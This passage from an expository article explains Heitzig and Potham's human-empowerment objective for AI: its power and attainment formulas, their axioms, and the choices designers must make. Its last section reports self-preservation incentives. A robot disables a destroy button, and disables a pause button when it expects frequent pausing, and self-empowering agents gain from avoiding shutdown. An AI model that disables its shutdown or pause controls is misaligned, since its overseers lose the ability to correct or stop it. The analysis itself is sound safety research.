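The average is over the next state s′, given what the person would do in pursuit of g and what the robot and everyone else would do. If the world ends before the person reaches the goal, attainment is zero. The discount factor γ is below 1, so goals that take longer count for less. The person's power, in bits, is then

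I(s) = log₂ Σ over g of C(s, g)^ζ

where ζ is a number greater than 1. Someone who can attain any of k goals with certainty and without delay has log₂ k bits, as with empowerment in a deterministic world. If the only goals are the four rooms, the board of switches adds nothing.

The formula for I(s) follows from seven axioms. Four of them make power depend on a sum over goals:

- The names of the goals do not matter.
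- Power rises whenever the attainment of any goal rises.
- A goal that is equally attainable in two states does not affect which state gives more power.
- Adding an unreachable goal changes nothing.

Under a fifth axiom, power rises if attainment shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, which makes ζ greater than 1. Another axiom requires that discounting all goals equally leaves the ranking of states the same, which leads to raising C to an exponent. The last axiom requires that a person's powers in two unconnected worlds add up, which produces the logarithm.

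The formula for C(s, g) is less well justified. Its six axioms require, among other things, that attainment be zero only if the person has no chance of reaching the goal, and that it depend only on the attainment expected at the next step. Many formulas satisfy all six, and Heitzig and Potham picked the simplest.

Reliability matters more when ζ is higher. In the earlier example, one state offered two targets with certainty and another offered three with 77% reliability. With ζ close to 1, the three targets give about 1.21 bits of power and the two give 1 bit. With ζ = 2, the three give only 0.83 bits. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, partly because it makes complete control over k outcomes worth log₂ k bits and k equally likely outcomes that the person cannot influence worth the exact opposite, −log₂ k.

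Because the measure includes a model of how people behave, it can account for their mistakes. In one such model, people choose better options more often, and a constant β sets how strongly they favour them. As the menu grows, they become less likely to pick the option they want. With ζ = 2, the robot offers about e^β − 1 options, which is 19 when β = 3. A robot that maximised channel capacity would keep adding options.

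The robot also has a reason to check instructions. Suppose a person wants it to do one of two things, gives the wrong instruction 10% of the time, and discounts each step by 1%. Attainment is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once, 0.96 if it asks for one confirmation, and slightly less if it asks for two, so it asks once. This assumes a robot whose only objective is the person's present power.

The attainment measure reduces the commitment problem but doesn't remove it, because a robot that also counts future power may hesitate longer when a choice is irreversible. Heitzig and Potham expect it to obey eventually, since a person whose orders it never followed could not attain either goal. But the incentive to delay can be strong. With ζ = 2, a person who is certain to get their choice of two outcomes after k steps has 1 − 0.029k bits of power while they wait. For k below 35, this is more than the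 zero bits they might have once the choice is final.

### What the designer has to specify

The list of goals matters most. Heitzig and Potham require only that every state belong to some possible goal, and they expect designers to derive the list from general data about people. They acknowledge that some goals may appear in many more variations than others, which would distort the measure. If the list had one entry for "be at home" and a thousand for different lamp settings, the robot would give most weight to people's ability to control their lamps.

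The paper's appendix suggests treating every possible state as a goal, which avoids having to choose a list. But on the toggle board, this brings back the original failure. The person can attain 64 states with the working board and 5 with the working doors, so with three steps and no discounting, the board gives 6 bits of power and the doors give 2.32. The measure improves on empowerment only to the extent that its list leaves out things people don't care about.

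Designers also have to supply a model of the world and a model of how people would behave under each goal, including goals those people do not have. If the behaviour model is too optimistic, the robot will overestimate what people can attain. To limit the damage, Heitzig and Potham make the robot more likely to choose actions that score higher on the measure, rather than having it always choose the highest-scoring one. The designers set how strongly it favours higher scores.

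Another choice concerns how to combine the power of different people. Heitzig and Potham use

P(s) = −log₂ Σ over people of 2^(−ξ × I(s))

where I(s) is each person's own power and ξ controls how strongly the measure protects those with the least. With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each give an aggregate of 2, while one with 7 bits and one with none give about −0.01. Unlike the plain sum, this measure favours the equal division. It also limits how far gains to others can justify taking away someone's last choice. If everyone starts with 1 bit, then reducing one person to zero can never be justified by gains to 2^ξ − 1 others, however large. With ξ = 1 that protects the person against one other. Protection against a billion others would need a ξ of about 30.

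When the number of people can change, the formula gives a higher value for fewer people. One person with 3 bits gives an aggregate of 3, while two such people give only 2. To avoid this, designers would have to keep everyone in the sum, including those who die, and decide how to treat people who are not yet born. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties of this kind, similar to those in theories of welfare, and call for independent attempts to find faults in their approach. So far they have analysed small theoretical examples and have not tested the measure with real people.

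They also describe a compromise between empowerment and goal inference. The robot would start with equal weight on all possible goals and change the weights as it learned about the person. If it learned slowly, it would mostly preserve options, and if it learned quickly, it would behave more like an ordinary assistant. This could handle the case of Maria's promise, since her request would raise the weight on goals that involve keeping it.

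### What follows for an agent that maximises its own empowerment

The toggle board would attract an agent waiting for its own task, just as the dial would, but a scrambled interface does not harm such an agent. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explain, the codes for an agent's own skills have no fixed meaning, so the agent loses nothing if two skills swap outcomes. A person's goals already have a meaning, so swapping their outcomes defeats them.

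The assistants in the bystander experiments were not rewarded for their own control, so the experiments do not show how often a self-empowering agent would harm people. But the argument behind the theorem still applies if the agent takes the user's place, because everyone else, including the agent's owner, is then a bystander.

Maximising its own attainment over a list of tasks could make such an agent better prepared, because the agent would ignore dials that are irrelevant to every task. But it would not make the agent safe, because the agent would still benefit from resources and from avoiding shutdown, which both help with most tasks.

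Maximising people's power instead of the agent's own does not remove the incentive for self-preservation either. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* gives the example of a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Under most settings the robot disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It usually leaves the pause button enabled, unless it expects people to press it too often. In one calculation, a person had 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without, and the robot disabled the pause button if it expected the person to press it more than about 9% of the time.

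This limit depends on how much the person relies on the robot. When the person's power is large, the robot accepts being paused at a rate of up to roughly 1 divided by the number of bits its help adds. If its help added 2 bits instead of 10, the robot would accept being paused about half the time. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that it might stop working at any moment, which would give it a reason to keep people from becoming dependent on it.
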